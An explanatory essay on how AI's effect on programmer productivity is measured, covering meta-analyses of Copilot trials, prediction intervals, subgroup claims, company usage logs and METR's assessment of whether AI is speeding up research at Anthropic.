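The trials of coding assistants found effects ranging from 55.8% less time with AI to 19% more. Chance explains part of that range. The rest comes from real differences in what AI did for people, or from differences in how researchers ran the studies. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can estimate how much of the variation chance doesn't explain.

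*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity from 14 studies. The studies include the trials by Peng, Cui, Paradis, Becker and their colleagues, and four studies without random assignment, but no self-reports. All 14 appeared between 2022 and 2025, and the most common tool was GitHub Copilot, so the results provide little evidence about current coding agents.

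### The average and the spread

Some of the studies measured time, and others counted commits or lines of code. To put the results on one scale, Maier and colleagues converted each one into Hedges' g. This is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual results typically lie from their average), with a slight correction for small samples. A positive g means people were more productive with AI. If a task takes 100 minutes on average without AI, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, a g of 0.33 means that AI saves about 13 minutes.

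The average across the 16 estimates was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Maier and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that AI has a different true effect in each study and estimates how much those effects vary. The estimated variance was 0.22, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47 for the true effects, larger than the average effect.

Maier and colleagues also report an I² of 99%. I² is the share of the variation between estimates that chance doesn't explain. As Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, it is only a proportion. A high I² doesn't by itself mean that the differences are large, though people often read it that way. If every study had a million participants, effects between 0.30 and 0.36 could produce an I² of 99%, even though the differences would be too small to matter. The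 variance of 0.22, rather than the I², shows that the differences here are large.

### What to expect in a new setting

A company that wants to know what AI will do for its own programmers needs a prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects in settings like those already studied. The confidence interval is narrower because it covers only the average. Siemens and colleagues give the formula

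average ± t × √(variance between studies + standard error²)

where *t* depends on the number of estimates and is 2.13 for 16 of them. Maier and colleagues report a standard error of 0.13, so the interval is

0.33 ± 2.13 × √(0.22 + 0.13²) = 0.33 ± 1.04

or about −0.7 to 1.4. By the same method, AI would make programmers less productive in about a quarter of comparable settings. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with a positive average, and neither result is a reason to dismiss the other.

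The interval is itself uncertain because it assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, and the width of that curve is estimated from only 16 estimates. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, used simulations to show that 95% prediction intervals cover 95% of true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. Any single interval may cover more or less, especially when there are few studies. The share given here as "about a quarter" could easily be a tenth or a third.

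"Comparable settings" also means settings with the tools of 2022 to 2025. Maier and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the average effect stayed stable. They take this as a sign that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains, but the evidence is weak. A running average changes slowly because it includes all the earlier studies, and the settings changed along with the tools. The three earliest studies all took place in laboratories, while three of the four from 2025 concerned open-source projects, where gains were smaller. Harder settings could therefore have offset the gains from better tools.

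### Laboratories, companies and open source

The setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies:

| Setting | Estimates | Average g | Estimates based on time | Estimates with a higher risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 7 | 7 |
| Company | 4 | 0.19 | 1 | 2 |
| Open source | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The setting may not fully explain why AI appeared to help more in the laboratory than with real work. Real projects do have old code, unwritten rules and reviewers, and Becker and colleagues found signs that such things slowed their developers down. But the last two columns show that the studies also differed in other ways. Every laboratory study measured time, while most of the others counted output. Maier and colleagues also judged every laboratory estimate to have a higher risk of bias, for example because people did one task after another and may have learned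 from the first. Across all settings, the estimates with a higher risk of bias averaged 0.50 and the others 0.08, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

Measuring effects in standard deviations, as g does, may also exaggerate the contrast between laboratory and company results. Suppose AI cuts task time by 20% in both settings. In a laboratory where everybody does the same 100-minute task, the standard deviation might be 30 minutes, so g would be about 0.67. In a company where tasks average 100 minutes but range from quick fixes to large features, the standard deviation might be 100 minutes, so g would be only 0.2.

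The averages for companies and open source are imprecise, and neither differs significantly from zero, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect in either setting. The trial by Cui and colleagues, conducted in companies, found 26% more pull requests, with an interval that excludes zero.

Even if the three averages are right, they leave 64% of the variance unexplained. The standard deviation within each setting is then about 0.38, twice the average effect for companies. If the effects are normally distributed, AI would still lower productivity in almost a third of companies.

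Maier and colleagues planned to test whether the underlying model or the type of coding task explained more of the variation. They dropped both analyses because several studies didn't name the exact model and the tasks were too varied to sort into useful categories. They also wrote to researchers whose studies lacked the statistics needed for inclusion, but none supplied them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, also calls for more systematic analysis of such background factors.

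A much larger meta-analysis covers work of all kinds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect 1,955 estimates from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People did better with AI than alone (average g = 0.53, I² = 92.9%). The gain was larger on tasks where AI alone outperformed the person alone. This may help explain why Becker's developers, who were experts on their own projects, gained so little.

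The choice of comparison could reverse the result. In the 171 estimates that also covered AI working alone, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the results vary so much that the averages imply little about any particular use of AI.

### Why one person's effect is hard to see

Results may differ between colleagues in the same office as well as between settings, but it is difficult to find out whether they do. A programmer who takes 90 minutes over one task without AI and 60 minutes over the next with it has saved half an hour only if the tasks were equally hard. Doing the same task twice doesn't solve the problem, because the second attempt benefits from the first.

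Suppose AI cuts everyone's time on every task by 20%. Suppose also that tasks that look alike vary in difficulty, so that about two-thirds of them take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as a typical one. If each person times one task with AI and one without, about 40% will find that the AI task took longer. They may conclude that AI doesn't suit them, although it helped everyone equally. If each person timed nine tasks with AI and nine without, about one in five would still see a slowdown.

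Medical researchers often make this mistake when they sort patients into "responders" and "non-responders". Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, discusses a trial in which 71 patients tried two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher one. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if response is a fixed trait, because a patient who responds to a small dose should also respond to a larger one. Senn attributes this to the same patient responding on some occasions and not on others.

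Researchers can look for real individual differences by comparing the spread of results in the two groups of a randomized trial. *How to Construct, Conduct and Analyze an Exercise Training Study?* (2018) recommends this for fitness research. People who don't train also improve or get worse by chance, so only the extra variation among those who train suggests that training affects people differently. The same check would work in AI trials, but it can't identify which people benefit.

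To identify people who benefit more than others from a treatment, researchers have to test the same person repeatedly with and without the treatment, as *Response heterogeneity* (2018) explains for psychiatry and chronic pain. Such trials are rare in medicine because they take a long time and the first treatment has to wear off before the next begins. METR's trials have this structure because each developer completed about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without. Peng and colleagues had each programmer write only one web server, so their data can't distinguish a programmer who gained a lot from Copilot from one who was already fast.

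### Interaction terms and random slopes

With repeated tasks, researchers can extend the equation that Becker and colleagues used. To test whether AI helps more with one type of task, they add an interaction term:

log T = α + β × AI + γ × Z + θ × (AI × Z) + δ × log F + ε

As before, *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast without AI, and *AI* is 1 if AI was allowed. *Z* is 1 for the type of task being studied, such as work in unfamiliar code, and 0 for other tasks. AI changes the time by a fraction e^(β + θ) − 1 for tasks of that type and e^β − 1 for other tasks. If θ is zero, AI changes the time for both by the same percentage.

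One could also give every developer a separate interaction term, but with 15 tasks each the results would be mostly noise. The usual solution is a model with random intercepts and slopes:

log Tᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βᵢ × AIᵢⱼ + δ × log Fᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here *i* labels the developer and *j* the task. The intercept αᵢ reflects how fast that developer works without AI, and the slope βᵢ is the effect of AI on that developer. The model assumes that the slopes follow a bell curve around the average effect and estimates how widely they vary.

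This assumption lets the model use everyone's results to improve the estimate for each person, which statisticians call shrinkage. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, explain it with two extremes. For a patient whom nobody has yet treated, the best guess is the average effect on other patients. For a patient with a very long record of both treatments, other people's results hardly matter. Between these extremes, the best estimate is a weighted average, and the weight on the person's own results is

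w = V ÷ (V + s²)

where *V* is the variance of the true effects between people and *s* is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose true time savings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a developer's own estimate has a standard error of 20 points. Then w = 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2. If the developer's own tasks suggest a saving of 50% and the group average is 6%, the shrunken estimate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 6, or about 15%.

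Extreme results are usually extreme partly by luck, so this is reasonable even though it can seem unfair to a developer who really did save 50%. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, works through simulated data on 12 asthma patients who tried two drugs up to three times each. The second drug's apparent advantage in a breathing test ranged from 50 to 348 millilitres across patients. But the variation from one attempt to the next was large enough to produce nearly all of that range, and the best estimate for every patient was close to the average of about 195 millilitres.

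### Who gained in METR's second trial

An independent reanalysis from March 2026 applied both methods to the data METR published from its second trial. Across returning and new developers combined, tasks took 6% less time with AI.

The analyst first grouped tasks by the time savings developers had forecast before METR randomly decided whether to allow AI. Tasks on which developers expected AI to save at least an hour took 12% less time with AI, and other tasks took 5% less. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, as they did in METR's first trial, though the difference is small compared with what many of them expected.

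The analyst then fitted random slopes for the developers. The average saving in that model was 7%, and the highest estimate for any one developer was 25%, a speed factor of 1.33.

The analyst also calculated that the average might have been 20% without the trial's selection effect. For this calculation, the analyst assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing, that the missing developers resembled the one with the highest estimate, and that the missing tasks had correspondingly larger savings.

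| Tasks or developers | Less time with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks in the published data | 6% | Estimate |
| Tasks with a forecast saving under an hour | 5% | Estimate |
| Tasks with a forecast saving of an hour or more | 12% | Estimate, with a cutoff chosen to favour large differences |
| The developer who gained most | 25% | Estimate after shrinkage |
| All tasks, including the missing ones | 20% | Scenario with deliberately high assumptions |

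Only the first four figures describe work that METR observed. The 20% is an assumption, and not an upper limit. One developer estimated that AI would have saved 90% of the time on some withheld tasks, far more than the scenario allows for.

The first four figures are less certain than they look, because the analyst gave no confidence intervals. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff after a first attempt, which used the forecast saving itself, gave odd results. The cutoff also mixes forecast saving with task length, because a task can only have a forecast saving of an hour if it would take at least an hour by hand. The 12% may therefore partly reflect longer tasks rather than better forecasts.

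In the reanalysis, among developers who agreed to work without AI on some tasks, even the one who gained most had a speed factor far below the median of 3 in METR's survey. Differences between the developers in this trial can't explain a gap that large. The rest must come from people and tasks missing from the trial, better tools, counting new tasks that people wouldn't have done by hand, or exaggeration.

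### Junior and senior workers

The most common claim about who benefits is that AI helps juniors more than seniors. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports gains of 21–40% for junior developers and 7–16% for seniors. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) also reports larger gains for juniors in its summary of the trial by Cui and colleagues, but little or no measurable gain for senior developers who knew their code.

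Becker and colleagues found a 19% slowdown in a trial of 16 developers, all of them experienced. People often cite this result as evidence that AI's effect depends on experience, but the trial had no junior developers for comparison.

Maier and colleagues found no significant difference by experience (p = 0.138), but this is little evidence against the claim. They classed everyone who worked in a company or on an open-source project as experienced, whether junior or senior, and the remaining studies had students or mixed groups.

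How much people gain from AI may depend more on their skill with it than on their skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject on their own, either with traditional resources or with a language model. Access to the model raised performance on average. The ability to get useful answers out of the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Participants stood in for workers early in their careers, so the result may not extend to experts.

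"Junior" can mean new to programming, new to the company, new to the code or young. A senior engineer who has just changed teams is also new to the code. If unfamiliar code is where AI helps, as Becker's results suggest, that engineer may gain more than a junior colleague who has worked on that code for two years.

### When to believe a claim about a subgroup

Medical researchers have decades of experience with subgroup claims that turned out to be wrong. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) gives guidance from a panel of 16 experts on identifying which patients benefit from a treatment. The panel warns against the usual practice of comparing men with women, then old with young, and so on. Each subgroup is small, so the comparison can miss real differences, and making many comparisons will turn up false ones. Every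 patient also belongs to several subgroups, and the results for those subgroups may conflict.

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited this guidance. They judged whether each claimed difference was credible by asking:

1. Did the researchers test only a few possible differences?
2. Did earlier evidence support the ones they tested?
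3. Did they avoid choosing cutoffs after looking at the data?
4. Does a statistical test make chance an unlikely explanation?

Analyses that searched for traits that change a treatment's effect tested a median of 17 traits. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 58%. Selby and colleagues found only 32% of the claims from such analyses credible. In judging credibility, they gave a lot of weight to whether the result held up in a separate group of patients.

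The one-hour split in METR's data does reasonably well on the first two questions, since the analyst tried few splits and the first trial's results were in the same direction. It fails the third, and there is no reported test for the fourth. It's reasonable to believe that developers can partly predict where AI will help, but not to rely on the figures of 12% and 5%.

The fourth question requires a test of the difference itself. Cui and colleagues found 27% more pull requests at Microsoft, with an interval that excludes zero, and 18% more at Accenture, with an interval that includes it. The difference is nine percentage points, with an interval from about −36 to 54, so these results don't show that Copilot worked at Microsoft and not at Accenture. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites gains of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.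 The gap between these ranges doesn't establish a difference either, because they presumably come from several ways of analysing the data. Confidence intervals for these experiments would be far wider.

A companion paper, *The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020), adds that subgroup results deserve particular caution when a trial finds no overall effect. That applies to METR's second trial, where the intervals for both groups of developers include zero. The exception is a treatment known to cause the same harm it prevents. Clot-dissolving drugs, for example, can prevent disability after a stroke but can also cause it through bleeding, so the average effect may be zero even though some patients benefit and others are harmed. AI arguably fits this exception, because it saves time on writing code but adds time for checking it.

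The companion paper also warns that a trait may only stand in for something else. Seniority might predict small gains because senior people know their code well, or because they get the hardest tasks. An employer can predict who will benefit without knowing which explanation is right, but needs to know before moving senior staff to unfamiliar projects to increase their gains from AI.

Kent, Paulus and colleagues prefer to group patients by their risk without treatment, predicted from many traits at once, and compare the benefit in each group. Selby and colleagues judged 87% of the claims from such analyses credible. A rough equivalent for AI is to group tasks by how long developers expect them to take without it. Developers would make these forecasts before random assignment, and researchers would fix the groups in advance.

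Reports should then give results both as percentages and in minutes, because an effect can be the same across tasks on one scale and differ on the other. If AI cuts the time for every task by 20%, it saves 6 minutes on a half-hour task and two hours on a ten-hour task. If a company also requires a 15-minute security review for every change made with AI, it would lose 9 minutes on each half-hour task and gain an hour and three-quarters on each ten-hour task, so it should allow AI only for the longer ones.

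## Usage logs and company records

Trials are struggling to recruit people who will work without AI, but companies already record much of what their programmers do. Code repositories date every saved change, issue trackers show when a team finished a feature, and AI tools log each session. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. No trial comes near that size, and collecting the data didn't require anyone to change how they worked.

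The records don't show how the same work would have gone without AI. Researchers can compare users with non-users, or a company with its own past, but both comparisons mix the effect of AI with the effects of other differences between the groups or periods.

A method called difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Suppose one firm adopts an AI tool in January, and its monthly code changes rise from 100 to 130 over the year. A second firm, which won't adopt the tool until later, goes from 80 to 88. The increases are 30% and 10%, so the tool's estimated effect is the difference, 20 percentage points. The firms can start at different levels, but the estimate is right only if the first firm's code changes would also have grown by 10% without the tool, which nobody can observe. If the firm bought the tool because it was about to expand, the estimate will include growth that the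 tool didn't cause.

### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton used this method on about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineering teams. The 718 firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the timing was partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some firms than at others. That makes the comparison more believable, although a firm keen to grow may also push its approvals through faster.

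| Outcome | After adopting coding assistants | After adopting coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Finished issues and projects | Slightly more (not significant) | Slightly more (not significant; at most 12%) |

An issue here is a piece of work that a team tracks until its code is running in the product. If agents led teams to take on bigger issues, a simple count of issues would miss some of the gain. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had become bigger.

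The August 2026 version of the paper traces the gap between code and finished software to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Jellyfish had summarised a preliminary version, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, as showing that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Anyone who cites the study should say which version they used.

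As in the Copilot trials, regular users probably gained more than these averages show. In an earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. That definition counts a firm as an adopter even if most of its engineers ignore the licence, and as a non-adopter even if many of them pay for their own subscriptions. Low use would shrink the estimates for both code and finished software, so it can't explain why code rose more.

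The study found no significant effect on jobs. For agents, it rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, which is informative. For engineers, it rules out only falls of more than 13.8%, so firms could have cut one engineering job in eight without the study detecting it.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a second study, in which Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that developers with AI did up to 180% more coding than those without it, but produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The developers with AI also released more in popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Robeco's *Code vs. ship*, an investor's newsletter about what appears to be the same study, reports nearly 300% more code files. Depending on the measure, a headline about this research could therefore claim that developers with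 AI produced almost 4 times, 2.8 times or 1.3 times as much, or that users noticed no gain.

Developers who choose to use AI may have been more productive anyway, which could inflate all of these figures. But this would probably inflate releases as well as code, so it doesn't easily explain why the gain shrinks at each stage. A likelier reason, and the one the researchers give, is that people still do most of the later work. Flat downloads are harder to interpret, because the extra apps may be poor or people may have no more time for apps than before.

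Human review may not remain a bottleneck. Anthropic also found that it was holding up its code, and now has Claude check every proposed change first. After testing this reviewer on old changes, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, and firms that have since automated some of their reviews could get more finished software from the same tools.

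### AI models as judges of time saved

Logs can show roughly how long someone worked with an agent. To calculate a speed factor, researchers also need to know how long the work would have taken without the agent, and some now ask an AI model to estimate this. This method produced the range of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff.

METR used one model to summarise long transcripts and another, GPT-5, to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to get the same results. It counted failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents as zero. To measure the time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed at least one message. If the day's results would have taken 20 hours by hand and the person typed in 24 windows, which total four hours, the factor is 5.

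Counting windows can overstate or understate the factor. It may record no time for someone who spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, which raises the factor, and it records ten minutes for someone who types a single short message, which lowers it.

METR compared the judge's time estimates with 34 made by its staff. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of two or three of the staff's. That is accurate enough to distinguish no gain from a tenfold one, but not a threefold gain from a fivefold one. The judge's estimates were also usually longer. When METR asked several staff how much Claude Code had sped up their day's tasks, all of their answers were below the judge's estimate. Since people often overestimate their own gains, this is a reason to doubt the top of the range, though METR's staff may be unusually cautious.

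METR calls the results a soft upper bound on its staff's productivity gain, mainly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample, such tasks made up about 47% of the time the judge estimated. If that person's speed factor were 4 and the extra tasks were worthless, the real gain would be about 2.1. The transcripts also leave out work people did without Claude Code. The bound is "soft" because someone might in theory gain even more from AI outside coding.

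The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials had developers do one task at a time, so they may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But someone running three agents may give them less important work, and data on seven people can't show how much of the gain is real.

Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to public data. It studied 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours it would have taken by hand, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day a contributor had worked on merged code.

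| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so days with more work than that suggest help from AI. Epoch's headline result is that the share of such days rose from 2% in the first quarter to 8% in the last. But the 2% represents only two days, and the share was lower for the rest of 2025 before rising clearly in 2026.

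The trend is more reliable than the absolute number of hours. The three judges agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger jobs, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day that one judge put at 24 hours of work could be ten hours by another's estimate. Epoch also spreads the hours for each pull request over the days on which its author saved changes, so an engineer who works for a week and saves everything on Friday will appear to have done all the work that day. That could happen in any quarter, so it probably doesn't explain the rise. Wordier code might explain part of it, although Epoch told the judges to go by difficulty, not length.

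Epoch doesn't know how many hours the engineers worked, so it can't give a speed factor. It calls its estimates an upper bound on time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

### Task, person, team and firm

The measured gain from AI also depends on whether the measurement covers a task, a person, a team or a whole firm. In a hypothetical example from METR, programmers write code four times as fast with an agent, and spend four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the speedup for each person is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

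When programmers produce more code with AI, their team may gain less than they do. If they send four times as much code for review but the reviewers can check only 50% more than before, the team finishes only 50% more changes. If customers don't want the extra features, the firm earns no more. A programmer, a team leader and a finance director could then truthfully report a fourfold gain, a 50% gain and no gain for the same month.

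The gain doesn't always shrink at higher levels. A programmer who spends a day with an agent making the company's tests run faster may finish nothing else that day, but saves time for everyone who runs the tests. A study of that programmer's own output would miss most of the benefit. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. To judge what the fixes were worth to the company, a reader would also need to know how much trouble the errors had caused.

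### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Claims that AI speeds up AI research matter for safety, because models might improve faster than people can test them and prepare for their risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for this kind of speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the faster progress, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

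For a long time, much of the public evidence came from surveys of Anthropic's staff. *wunan's Shortform* discusses a system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of over 3, which suggests that a few people claimed very large gains. The median for Mythos Preview was about 4. By November 2026, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12. Some of this rise could be due to differences in who was asked and how, since the figures come from heavy users, research staff and informal reports.

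Staff surveys can also make a model look safer than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

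### What eight times the code implies

Anthropic's count of merged code doesn't depend on people's estimates of their own speed. According to Kwa, code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anyone who wrote some of the code in the previous twelve months counts as a contributor, so someone in sales who makes one small change lowers the average for a year.

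Kwa's figure of about 2.8 times the research comes from a simple formula:

research uplift = M^β

where *M* is the growth in code output (here 8) and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI (here 0.5). This formula assumes that researchers still spend the same share of their time coding. Kwa also tested what happens if they don't, by varying the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

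| Elasticity | Speedup in coding needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The result hardly changes with the share of time researchers now spend coding. If they spend little time on it, AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce so much code, and they have gained many hours for other work. If they spend most of their time coding, a smaller speedup is enough to explain the output, but they benefit from it for more of the day.

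The result depends much more on β. Kwa set it at 0.5 because most people asked found that reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding, exactly 2 if they spent a third, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. So even assuming the new code is as good as the old, the claim of an uplift above 2 holds only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time.

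AI may make code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for tasks with AI. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83, which reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person to about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the research uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025 and output per person more than tripled after that. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or writing it because it's fun. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

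An uplift of somewhat more than 2 seems plausible, but Anthropic could test it far better than outsiders can. The company could publish how its researchers divided their time before and after AI, and how many lines of code similar changes now take.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Because research also needs computing power, it speeds up by less than the researcher uplift. Kwa uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research speed rises with the 0.55th power of researcher uplift when computing power stays the same. By this estimate, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires an uplift of 3.5.

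Cotra, who works at METR, arrives at a much larger number because the threshold concerns the growth of capabilities, which come partly from training models with more computing power. If only software progress speeds up, it has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better software requires both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the uplift in labour has to be the square of that range, or 4 to 9. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that sustaining a doubled pace now takes an uplift of about 10.

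Estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling range from 3.5 to 40. Redwood Research put it at about 5.3, and Anthropic's April system card implied something like 40. With estimates this far apart, a staff survey can't show whether the company has passed the threshold, so someone has to measure progress directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March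 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

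The table shows how much the answer for this one company depends on what people measure.

| Whose output | Outcome measure | Factor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Lines of code merged per day, April–June 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Researchers | Their own estimates of their output, March 2026 | 4 | The same projects without any AI model |
| Researchers | Kwa's estimate of research output, April–June 2026 | About 2.5 | 2021–2024 |
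| The company | Growth of the capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 | Growth from March 2024 to October 2025 |

The last row concerns a growth rate, and AI is only one possible reason it rose. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

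A new way of training could be one such factor. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the industry's best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show a similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training methods later.

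This is a serious alternative, and another year of scores might distinguish it from growing help from AI. A new training method should raise the pace once, while growing help from AI should keep raising it. METR may already have evidence that distinguishes the two, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause.

### Redacted evidence

METR explains in the first paragraph of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether a finding depended on them. The report also lists the important evidence METR could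 and couldn't discuss.

Disclosing that evidence has been withheld is much better than leaving it out without mention, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they still can't check them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published index does. That may be right, since METR found the hidden evidence more informative. But METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, so even someone who had seen all of it could reasonably doubt the factor of 2.

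An earlier case shows what outsiders can miss when they read only the public version of a company's report. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga (2026) reported, not yet twice as fast as without AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models at the time was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early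 warning threshold.

"Not yet twice" in August and "about twice" in November may seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI, while METR compared progress with the company's past. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, today's pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be twice as fast as it used to be, but about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2).

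## How medicine standardised its reports, and whether it helped

In the early 1990s, reports of clinical trials often omitted how the researchers had decided which patients got the treatment, a detail as basic to a trial as the baseline is to a claimed speedup.
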